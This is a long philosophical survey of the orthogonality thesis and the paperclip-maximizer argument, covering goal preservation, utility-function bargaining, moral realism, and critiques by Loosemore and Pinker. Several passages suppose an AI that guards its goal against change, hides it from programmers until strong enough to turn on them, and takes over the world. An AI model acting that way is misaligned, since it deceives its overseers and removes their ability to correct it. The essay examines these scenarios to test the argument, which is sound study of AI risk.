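Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, distinguishes two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and strongly accessible if it can also conclude that the thought is true. Häggström says that all the thoughts on the list must be weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because we can think about them and a superintelligence has every mental ability we have.

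Greater intelligence can make some thoughts less accessible in the strong sense. Häggström's example is the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. A small child might believe this, but a cleverer mind is less likely to, because intelligence helps us reject falsehoods as well as discover truths.

He then applies the distinction to the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, its utility is zero and the thought is false. On this account, the machine's intelligence leads it to reject the thought, so the rejection doesn't show a gap in that intelligence.

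This answer works only if we measure utility by the machine's own goal, which is not what Müller and Cannon meant. Häggström also considers a reading closer to theirs, in which "negative utility" means less pleasure and more suffering in the world. A superintelligence could work out that killing everyone has negative utility in this sense, so the thought would be strongly accessible to it, but it would still need a reason to care. Even a strongly accessible thought does not give the machine a new goal unless the machine chooses its actions by it.

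The machine can think any of these thoughts, but it acts on one only when it expects this to affect how many games it wins. It will usually act on thoughts about electricity and bank robbery, but not on thoughts about honour. If the referee disqualified players for bribery, however, it would start acting on thoughts about honour too, because dishonourable play could lose it games.

### Four possible reasons for never giving up the goal

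Müller and Cannon asked what would prevent a generally superintelligent agent from reflecting on its goals and changing them. They considered four possible answers and thought that all of them conflicted with how humans behave. Häggström goes through them one at a time.

Häggström immediately rejects the possibility that the agent is unable to reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence by definition outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, and humans reflect on their goals.

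Häggström is less sure about a superintelligence that could reflect but never does. It would reflect on its instrumental goals constantly, since choosing good ones is much of what makes it intelligent, but it might think about its final goal only occasionally. People sometimes find it useful to look at their lives from the outside, and they seem more inclined to do this than other animals are, so perhaps a cleverer machine would do it even more. Häggström admits that this is a wild extrapolation and says the answer may depend on the machine's design.

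The superintelligence might revise its goals but not act on the revision. Häggström says this makes no sense for an AI, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. If a machine announced that it now wanted to preserve ecosystems but carried on making paperclips, it would not have changed its goal.

Finally, it might reflect on its goals but never revise them. This is close to Häggström's view. Because of goal preservation, he expects a superintelligence to change its final goal rarely or never, except in special situations. An example is when a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changes its goal.

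### A billion paperclips or a thousand

Suppose a paperclip maximizer is considering whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, which is Häggström's example. It predicts the results of each choice. The numbers here are invented:

| Choice | Paperclips | Hectares of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to preserving ecosystems | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |

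The machine needs a standard for comparing these choices, and because it has not changed its goal yet, it still uses the number of paperclips. A billion is more than a thousand, so it keeps its goal. If it already wanted to preserve ecosystems, it would choose the ecosystem goal from the same table, because five million hectares is better than none.

A more intelligent machine would fill in the table more accurately and might discover choices that nobody else had thought of, but greater intelligence would not make it start choosing by the column for forests. A maximizer could know exactly how good the switch would be for wildlife, and even write the best available case for it, yet have no reason of its own to switch.

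Under uncertainty, the machine can use the same method with expected numbers of paperclips. If keeping the goal gave it only a 1% chance of making the billion paperclips, and otherwise left it with none, the expected number would be 10 million, still far more than a thousand. Switching would look better only if that chance fell below one in a million.

The machine can make this calculation without being fond of its goal or valuing its own survival. Bostrom suggests that for software agents, which can copy themselves, keeping the same final goal may matter more than survival. If the machine could build a replacement that would make two billion paperclips, it would let itself be scrapped.

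Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives an example in which the same reasoning even leads a machine to change its goal. The machine wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Each press of the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and each press of the right button changes its goal back. Suppose it has time for ten presses. If it starts with the left button, it will alternate and press left five times. It could keep its goal by pressing only the right button, but then it would never press left, so the best way to achieve its goal is to let the goal change. Gallow also finds that if an agent's desires were picked at random, instrumental rationality would give it some bias towards preserving them, which is a much weaker claim than that it will always preserve them.

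### Does the machine's present goal settle the matter?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that goal preservation does not follow from instrumental rationality. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means necessary for a goal it has. But an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it, so it is not instrumentally irrational for failing to pursue it.

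In one example from the debate, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She works hard that day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall. On this view, she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

A commenter in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows she won't get one unless she presses it. Southan answered similar criticism by saying that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still regard failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have that goal by then.

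That may be true of some goals. A person who wants to eat cake whenever they feel like it loses nothing if they stop feeling like it. But people also care about what will happen when they no longer want anything. A mother buys life insurance so that her children will have enough money after her death, even though she wouldn't be there to mind if they were poor. The paperclip maximizer's goal is like the mother's, because its utility function counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe, whether or not the machine still has that goal.

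We can write the difference as two ways of scoring the future. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, let *V*₀ be the value that the machine's present goal gives to a state, and let *V*ₜ be the value given by whatever goal the machine has at time *t*. A machine that preserves its goal chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + *V*₀(*s*₃) + …

Another machine might instead use

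*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + *V*₃(*s*₃) + …

A comment elsewhere in that discussion pointed out that a machine using this second formula would immediately want to give itself a very easy goal. It might decide to want the stars to shine, and then get a perfect score without doing anything. Such a machine could be generally intelligent, so not every possible mind would preserve its goals. But it would not be a paperclip maximizer, because it would give up all its paperclips for an easier goal.

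Southan and colleagues addressed the broad claim that instrumental rationality alone leads almost any agent to keep its goals. Defenders of the maximizer need only the much weaker claim that one machine could coherently score the whole future by its present goal.

### Whether all intelligence is instrumental

Häggström observes that everything his maximizer thinks about serves its goal of making more paperclips, including its reasoning about whether to change that goal. He also says he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He thinks we should regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone provides a clear counterexample. Both premises of the standard argument would then use "intelligence" in the same sense, and Müller and Cannon's objection would fail.

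This claim is hard to test. Whatever a person thinks about, we can usually name a goal afterwards that the thinking served, even if it was only to satisfy curiosity. And if someone reasoned their way to a new final goal, we could always say that they had been serving a deeper one. To answer the charge of inconsistency, Häggström needs only the weaker claim that every ability required for taking over the world could serve a single fixed goal. The example of the general who thinks about everything from ammunition to morale in order to win a war makes this fairly easy to believe.

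Häggström also has to explain why humans change their goals if a more intelligent machine would not. He suggests that we change them because we are confused. We don't know clearly what our final goals are, or even whether we have any, so we try out different aims until one seems to suit us. A maximizer, by contrast, knows what it wants. Häggström thinks its nearest human equivalent may be a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. This isn't a very good comparison, since many addicts desperately wish they didn't want the drug, and the maximizer has no such wish.

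Bostrom similarly suggests that people may let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. But he accepts that we sometimes change the goals themselves and not just our beliefs about them. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. Perhaps they already want to become a person who loves somebody in that way, or to experience being a parent. In either case, the new goal would grow out of an old one, and a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would have no old goal of this kind.

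Dung offers two further explanations. The first is that the final goals of humans are basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by thinking about them. The second is that humans do revise their final goals, but AI systems differ because their training sets their goals independently of their reasoning. The first seems too narrow. A hunger striker still feels hungry, but it would be strange to say that food is therefore what they ultimately care about, and that the cause they are starving for is only a means. The second is more promising, although it depends on how people build the machine.

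### The circle in Häggström's answer

Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise by some more fundamental standard that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, and change its goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, and then pursue that".

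With this reply, no possible evidence could count against the theory, because if a machine stops making paperclips, one can always say it never had the paperclip goal. Häggström acknowledges part of this problem. He admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. The assumption would fail if there were moral truths that moved every sufficiently intelligent mind to act on them, though he doubts that there are.

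The table of paperclips and forests answers the critics' question of why a machine that chooses by paperclips would plot to get more electricity but would not act on its thoughts about honour. The line is not arbitrary, because no one has to add a special rule to stop the machine from thinking about ethics. But the table leaves open whether a general mind could go on choosing by paperclips for ever, because it starts with a mind that does so.

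The calculation also covers only changes that the machine chooses. People's goals often change without any decision. The chess coach who comes to love a rival's style of play doesn't first weigh the results of loving it. A machine's goal might likewise change because of damage, faulty self-improvement, or an effect of long reflection that it failed to predict.

A maximizer that foresaw such a change would try to prevent it. Suppose it believes that reading moral philosophy has a 1% chance of making it switch to preserving ecosystems. On the figures in the table, this risk would reduce its expected output by just under 10 million paperclips, so it would read the books only if it expected to gain more than that by understanding people better. It might also read them in small doses, or have another program summarise them. These precautions could fail, so having a reason to preserve its goal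 doesn't guarantee that the machine will succeed.

How much the circularity matters depends on what each side is trying to prove. Müller and Cannon conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. To rebut this, a defender of the risk argument can't simply assume that a general mind could keep an arbitrary goal, since that is one of the things the argument must establish. But someone who calls the maximizer a contradiction must show that the assumption conflicts with general intelligence. Müller and Cannon don't claim to have shown this, and they end their paper by warning that they "could well be wrong somewhere".

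On LessWrong, a reader suggested to Müller and Cannon that people who seem to change their final goals are really changing lesser goals for the sake of deeper ones. They replied that perhaps an agent does need to keep some goal fixed to judge anything at all, and that they had no theory of such judgments to offer. If reflection does need a fixed standard, the number of paperclips could be that standard, and a machine could reflect indefinitely without giving it up. A critic who disagrees needs to identify some other standard that a maximizer would have to accept.

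## A maximizer offered a reason to change its goal

A machine that judges everything by the number of paperclips will still give up its goal if doing so produces more paperclips. This can happen when other agents care what its goal is. They may spare the machine, trade with it or trust it once its goal is different, and this may lead to more paperclips than keeping the original goal would. Critics of the maximizer usually have a different kind of reason in mind, because they expect a very intelligent machine to discover that paperclips are not worth making.

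### Bargaining away two thirds of the goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a machine that starts out less clever than a human and wants only paperclips. It makes itself smarter, then realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them, and they would probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Then it realises that everyone else still has reason to fear it, and changes the weights to one third each for paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. It also makes its code easier to read, so that people can check that the change is real.

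By the time the machine is strong enough to overrule humanity, it no longer wants to. It searches itself for a hidden program that would turn it back into a paperclip maximizer, in case its earlier self planted one. Later it spreads into space and meets thousands of rivals. Competition with them forces it to trade away more and more of its original goal, until paperclips are only a small part of what it pursues.

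The changes lead to more paperclips because other agents respond to what the machine wants as well as to what it does. In one of the paper's examples, a machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it can make 1,000 paperclips with her help and 300 without it, and that giving her the reward reduces the total by 200. Once Alice has helped, giving her the reward would only lower the count, so the machine would keep it. Alice can work this out in advance, so she doesn't help, and the machine makes 300 paperclips.

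Now suppose the machine first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 500 paperclips, and lets Alice inspect the code. After she has helped, paying her gives it a utility of 800 and cheating her gives it 500, so it pays. Alice can work this out, so she helps, and the machine ends up with 800 paperclips instead of 300. It couldn't have done this by keeping its old goal and intending to pay, because Alice would have known that a machine with the old goal would cheat her.

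Miller and colleagues expect a machine to change its utility function only if it expects to do better by the old one. Usually it must also care how others treat it, and they must be able to see at least part of what it wants. If it could fool everyone into believing that it had changed, it would do that instead. In one of their stranger examples, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies and visibly changes itself so that it hates green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

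Bostrom had already listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its own final goal. Two involve other agents, who may trust it more after the change or may simply prefer it to have a different goal. The other two could arise even if it were alone. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Or part of its utility function might take up so much memory, and matter so rarely, that deleting it would be worthwhile.

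### Strong and weak orthogonality

Miller and colleagues offer their cases as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis because a more intelligent machine understands bargaining better, so its intelligence affects which goal it ends up with. They distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The weak version is that more or less any such combination is possible in some environment. The bargaining cases count only against the strong version, and the published paper has "strong" added to its title.

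How much of its goal a machine gives up depends on its neighbours. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has nothing to gain by changing, so it keeps wanting paperclips. If it has a few powerful neighbours, it will probably make some concessions. If it is one of many evenly matched machines fighting over scarce resources, it may have to give up nearly everything it wanted, because any machine that refuses to change its goal will lose to the machines that do change.

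This does create a difficulty for the usual takeover story. People can switch the maximizer off before it becomes powerful, and that is when the machine in the story starts making concessions. A maximizer that kept its goal would have to get through this period without anyone discovering that goal. Miller and colleagues say its best option would be to fool people until it was strong enough to turn on them, which might or might not work. But the charge of inconsistency is that no such machine could exist in any environment, and a defender needs only the weak version of the thesis to answer it.

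### A mountain of paperclips

Häggström gives a more dramatic example of the same reasoning. A stronger machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer, identifies its goal by reading its source code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying would lead to far more paperclips than refusing, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

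Häggström notes that once the maximizer has heard the ultimatum, it should obey under both classical theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action that will cause the best results, and under evidential decision theory, the action that would be the best news about what will happen.

He adds that the example doesn't seem to work under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory that its supporters developed partly to deal with blackmail. Under this theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a rule that others may already have predicted, and ask which rule would lead to the best results overall. The stronger machine can read the maximizer's code, so it knows before making the threat whether the maximizer would give in. If it threatens only machines that would give in, it won't threaten a maximizer that would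 refuse.

Let *N* be the number of paperclips that the maximizer would make if nobody interfered, and let *p* be the probability that the stronger machine leaves it alone if it is the kind of machine that refuses. If a machine that would obey is certain to receive the ultimatum, then refusing is the better rule when

*p* × *N* > 10¹⁷

The Earth contains enough iron for about 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips of one gram each. A maximizer that expected to use all of it should be a refuser even if *p* were as low as one in ten billion. But a maximizer that could make only 10¹⁶ paperclips by itself should accept, because the heap is ten times that size. A refuser also loses everything if the stronger machine makes the threat anyway and carries it out. But whichever theory the maximizer uses, it is still trying to get as many paperclips as it can.

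### What the deals show about the charge

In these stories a general mind stops being a paperclip maximizer, as critics predicted, but it never decides that ecosystems or people matter more than paperclips. If the kidnapper had wanted staples, the same reasoning would have produced a staple maximizer. If a powerful paperclip maximizer had kidnapped a machine that wanted to preserve ecosystems, the captive might have agreed to make paperclips in return for a large nature reserve. The new goal depends on who has the power, so these changes are poor evidence that intelligence leads towards better goals.

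The deals challenge the view that goal preservation would keep a maximizer's goal safe forever, because after the first change the machine judges the next one by its new goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximizer. To make sure they can trust each other, both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a third machine, whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal too.

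Suppose war would leave the universe with 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave it with 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared goal, war is worth 100 and giving in is worth 200, so both machines give in. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although it agreed to each change for a reason that seemed good at the time. It could have protected itself by including in its first change a rule against accepting any later change that was bad for paperclips, but the thumbtack maximizer would then have had less reason to trust it.

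### Three conditions for a moral truth to work

A moral truth would be a different kind of reason, because it wouldn't depend on who was stronger. Häggström imagines a machine that wants only to win at Go and learns that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. The machine can agree and reply that it cares about Go, not the Ten Commandments.

A moral truth could change the machine's goal only if there were moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would move the agent to act on them (roughly what philosophers call moral internalism). Häggström tested Omohundro and Bostrom's theory of AI goals against moral realism in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), and he now calls the combination of all three conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts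 that it is true but thinks it would be unwise to give it a probability of zero.

If all three conditions held, critics would be right that no sufficiently intelligent machine could remain a paperclip maximizer, unless maximizing paperclips happened to be morally right. But people might be no safer. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure matters morally. If that were true, a machine that acted on it would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is surely not human brains.

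Philosophers disagree about these conditions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The survey doesn't settle which view is true, but critics who rely on the full combination are relying on something that most of these specialists probably don't believe.

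### Whether a machine could learn that paperclips are not worth making

Moral realists who expect a superintelligence to find the moral truth often compare morality with mathematics. A machine that takes over the world must know calculus and that no bachelor is married, and it has to learn such facts by reasoning because it can't see or touch them. If moral facts are like this, it would be odd for a mind that can reason about everything else to miss them. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But a paperclip maximizer may not be a moral agent in that sense, and the paper says only that there is "a decent chance" of humans and AI agreeing about morality.

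The comparison with mathematics is flawed because a machine has to learn arithmetic to make paperclips. If it got its arithmetic wrong, its factories would fall down. But it could be wrong about whether pleasure is good and still make just as many paperclips, as long as it knew what people believed about pleasure. Even so, a superintelligence might well discover moral facts, if there are any, while trying to understand everything else.

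Those who make this argument also appeal to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. They say anyone who thinks clearly can see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that a far more intelligent mind would likewise see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. But Parfit specified that the man has no false beliefs. He knows exactly how much an operation on Tuesday will hurt, so learning more facts about pain wouldn't change his mind. If his preference is irrational, a person can be irrational in this way without being ignorant about pain or calendars, and perhaps a machine can too.

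*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports the philosopher David Pearce's claim that the scale from pain to pleasure reveals "the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value". On this view, a machine that could examine its own pains and pleasures would discover more directly what is good and bad. This could apply only to machines that feel, and nobody has shown that a machine needs feelings to plan well. Even a machine that felt pain would need a further reason to care about pain in others.

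Müller and Cannon consider a defender who denies that there is anything to learn. On this view, making as many paperclips as possible and making as few as possible are equally good goals, so nobody can really reflect on goals. They reply that someone who believes this can call human extinction a risk only "in my ethics", and can't discuss that risk with a person who would welcome extinction. They also object that defenders never state or justify the assumption.

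Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is very sceptical about moral realism but discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who isn't a moral realist but is just as certain as the realists that it is wrong to stomp on babies. In any case, a defender of the maximizer only needs to say that the machine could know its goal was bad and still not care, which doesn't require all goals to be equally good.

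### Knowing what is right and not caring

Müller and Cannon find this possibility doubtful too. They point out that Kant expected more rational beings to understand morality better and to have a stronger motive to act on it, while Hume denied this. They ask whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, whether there could be a superintelligence with no motivation at all, and whether such a machine would be dangerous. Only the first question matters here, because a paperclip maximizer does have a motivation, though only to make paperclips.

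Bostrom argues that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because a strong enough desire for paperclips could override a moral belief. He also suggests that a machine could pursue a goal with great intelligence while having nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. But *The domain of orthogonality* objects that moral truths that motivate by themselves would rule out a large part of his graph of possible agents. The objection is fair if these truths motivate every intelligent agent strongly enough to outweigh its other desires. The claim that a desire for paperclips could always be stronger assumes that moral beliefs have only limited power to motivate, which Hume's opponents needn't accept.

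Dung has a better answer, which works even if the strongest form of internalism is true. On that view, nobody can sincerely judge that an action is right without feeling some motivation to do it. The usual counterexample is an amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and is completely unmoved by their conclusions. Internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but say that the professor isn't making real moral judgements, and is only using the words or doesn't fully grasp the concepts.

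The same applies to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. If internalism is true, it never sincerely judged that killing was wrong. Dung calls this "not comforting," since the superintelligence may have known everything the professor knows and still killed everyone.

If a machine can't make sincere moral judgements only because it lacks the motivation they require, it can still pass all our ordinary tests of understanding. It can predict what a judge will decide, find the flaw in a moral argument and give good advice to a person with a guilty conscience. A critic might object that the machine still lacks something humans have, and so isn't fully general. But to show that the missing motivation is a gap in intelligence, the critic would have to name a task that the machine would fail without it, even when it wanted to succeed.

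### Petersen's superethical machine

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show how a superintelligence could be moral without assuming that some moral truth motivates everyone. He starts from the difficulty of programming a goal. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves many details open, so the machine will have to learn exactly what its final goal is.

This leads to a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary, and the machine hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they ultimately want. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to care more about good company than about money, we think his values have changed and he is better for it.

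Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning how well an agent's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence can guide learning without being a goal. A coherent agent also has to plan for its future selves, and software can copy itself so easily that it may be unclear which copies count as the same agent. Following a suggestion of Bostrom's, Petersen groups such agents by the goal that runs through them, which he calls a "teleological thread". He then extends the thread back to the machine's designers, who passed their goals on to the machine just as it passes its goal on to later versions of itself. The designers' goals therefore help determine what the machine's goal really is. The designers got their goals from other people, and there is no clear point at which to stop tracing them back. The machine therefore looks for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which Petersen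 thinks is at least very close to ethical reasoning.

The appeal to personal identity is weaker for a paperclip maximizer than for a person. Philosophers such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel try to extend our concern for our own future to other people, but a maximizer has no such concern to extend. It doesn't mind whether it, a copy or a stranger makes the paperclips, and it can accept that the line between itself and others is blurred without caring more about anyone. Requiring its goals to be coherent doesn't solve this problem. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that the emperor Caligula could have had a perfectly coherent aim of making everyone suffer as much as possible.

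Petersen also argues that indifference to future Tuesdays is incoherent. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her there. Hortense works against herself because what she wants changes twice a week. A paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

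Petersen's argument makes maximizers less likely but doesn't rule them out. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical, and he makes an exception for goals simple enough to program in advance. He says "we would still be in serious trouble" if someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and this goal were enough to produce a superintelligence.

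### What people do when they reflect

Critics often rely on the fact that people revise their goals. Scrooge is fictional, but most readers find his change believable. In Dickens's story, the ghosts show him his lonely childhood, the sister he loved, the woman who left him and his own neglected grave. He already cared about all of these, though he had buried the feeling. A paperclip maximizer would have no such memories for the ghosts to appeal to, and it would probably consider only whether their visit could help it make more paperclips.

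Totschnig thinks that mixed feelings of this kind can't explain every human revision. He says people also change their goals when they come to a new view of where value comes from, and this is true of some people, such as religious converts. He argues that a general AI would understand that a goal is valid only if it serves some value, so it wouldn't simply accept whatever goal its makers had given it. But if every goal needs a value to support it, we can also ask what supports that value. Eventually we reach something the agent just cares about, and critics haven't shown why that couldn't be the number of paperclips.

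Häggström's drug addict may know that robbing his mother is wrong and feel terrible about it, but do it anyway. This is the situation Bostrom described, in which a moral belief has some force but a stronger desire, here the craving, overrides it. Other addicts quit, sometimes for the sake of a child or a parent, so either motive can win in a human being. The conflict would not arise in an agent with no motive opposing the craving.

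Great intelligence doesn't seem to make people good either. Stuart Armstrong observes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that scientists have ranged from the humane Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and include Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs through the post. These examples are hand-picked and all human, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence. On the other side, Dung discusses evidence from the philosopher Peter Railton that psychopaths have some cognitive deficits. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, an AI that learned as we do might usually pick up some morality, though Railton doesn't claim that an AI can only be built that way.

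### Many resting places, or few, or one

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures all possible final goals as points in a space. A machine that revises its goal moves from point to point and may eventually reach one where it stops. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most points are possible stopping points, presumably including the paperclip goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, the only stopping point is the goal that morality prescribes, or one of several such goals if morality leaves some choices open.

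There could also be a moderate number of goals at which reflection settles. A machine would then tend to move towards one of them, depending on the goals it started with. Designers couldn't give a superintelligence just any goal, but they could try to start it with goals that would lead to a good one. This seems a natural result if reflection mainly makes an agent's aims more coherent, because a kind person and a Caligula could each become more coherent without agreeing.

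Armstrong uses "convergence" for the rival thesis that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that an opponent of orthogonality doesn't need a claim this strong. Someone could reasonably believe that most superintelligences would end up with similar goals while a few did not. That would matter for predicting what AI will do, but a paperclip maximizer would still be possible. To show that the maximizer is inconsistent, a critic has to show that no general mind could keep paperclips as its goal, even one with no rivals to bargain with.

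Häggström also mentions the possibility that a machine's goal never stabilizes, in which case every paperclip maximizer would eventually become something else. But the definition of a maximizer doesn't specify how long it must pursue paperclips, and one whose goal changed after a thousand years might have used up the Earth in the first hundred.

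## A machine that knows its instructions were a mistake

In Bostrom's version of the story, the machine makes paperclips because its programmers made a mistake. A superintelligence would almost certainly discover this. It could read their emails, or ask them, and learn that nobody wanted the Earth turned into paperclips. Some critics argue that a machine that intelligent would then correct the mistake, so a story in which it carries on contradicts itself. Their argument depends on whether a machine can know that its goal was an error and still pursue it, not on any moral truth about paperclips.

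### The nanny with the dopamine drip

Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) makes the most detailed case for this view. The nanny is an AI whose programmers tell it to make people as happy as possible. It works out that the surest method is an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical assumed in the story to cause pleasure, and it forces everyone onto one.

Loosemore took the dopamine drip example from a magazine article, but the complaint is older. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and ends up covering the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

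Loosemore tries to turn Hibbard's objection into a strict contradiction. He thinks the people who tell these stories have a particular design in mind, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge as statements whose symbols each have a definite meaning, draws conclusions from them by rules, and picks the plan with the highest expected utility. He says these people also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine acts on any conclusion it reaches, whatever anyone says about how that conclusion might have gone wrong.

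But a superintelligence would know that it makes mistakes. Its abstract concepts are imprecise, its knowledge goes out of date, its probabilities contain errors, and changes to its reasoning software may have unexpected effects. It also has to cut long calculations short, and the answer may depend on where it stops. Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that a plan to drug everyone is exactly what a design error would look like. The story can continue only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care. It would then act as if it were infallible while knowing that it wasn't, and Loosemore doesn't believe any coherent intelligence could tolerate this.

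In a longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore adds an argument about how the machine developed. If the nanny can ignore overwhelming evidence of a mistake when it plans the drips, he argues, it probably "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", and so would never have learned enough to become superintelligent.

### The design Loosemore prefers

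Loosemore predicts that a machine with this fault would find it and repair itself. Its designers would probably ask it to help improve its own design, and it would tell them that its reasoning was unstable long before anyone gave it access to the dopamine. To avoid becoming more unstable, it would recommend a design that took as much context into account as possible. It wouldn't need to share any human values to do this. The new design would also leave the final decision to "checking code", which compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended.

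He calls the better design Swarm Relaxation. It has a great many small elements, most of which don't stand for anything in particular, that keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A host planning wedding seating does something similar. Couples should sit together, feuding cousins far apart, and the deaf uncle near the speeches. No single wish decides the plan, and the host keeps moving people around until nobody's seat is too bad. A nanny that worked this way would weigh smiling against consent, friendship, fresh air and thousands of other things, so a plan that produced only smiles would do badly.

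Loosemore points out that nobody has built a generally intelligent machine using the logical design, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people are swarm relaxation intelligences.

This is a reasonable suggestion for designers, but it doesn't show that the other kind of machine is impossible. Some of the seven billion have been tyrants, so the swarm doesn't always protect people. It does so only if its constraints include things that matter to them. A wedding host who cared only about the flowers could weigh a thousand considerations about flowers and still seat the cousins together.

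### Pinker's brilliant imbecile

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the complaint to many more readers. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he calls the paperclip story and similar scenarios "self-refuting". They require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI "so brilliant" that it can rewire brains and "so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker later repeated the charge in nearly the same words in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

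The point about careless designers affects only how likely the story is, while the point about the AI could show that the story is contradictory. Pinker supports the point about the AI by saying that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means. He says a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the lamp only in a television comedy. He adds that intelligence also includes finding the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.

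Pinker is right about both abilities, but the paperclip maximizer can have them. It can understand "Kill the light" as well as a person can. It would also be good at balancing conflicting goals if it had any, but its only goal is to make paperclips, so protecting people's lives is not a competing goal. Pinker also gives the example of an AI that keeps the water behind a dam at a fixed level and floods a town. If maintaining the water level is its only goal, it has no conflict to resolve.

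Earlier in the same article, Pinker argues against the fear that a clever machine would automatically want to dominate us. He writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. This view is very close to the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a brilliant machine with a silly goal isn't an imbecile, because a silly goal is not a flaw in its thinking.

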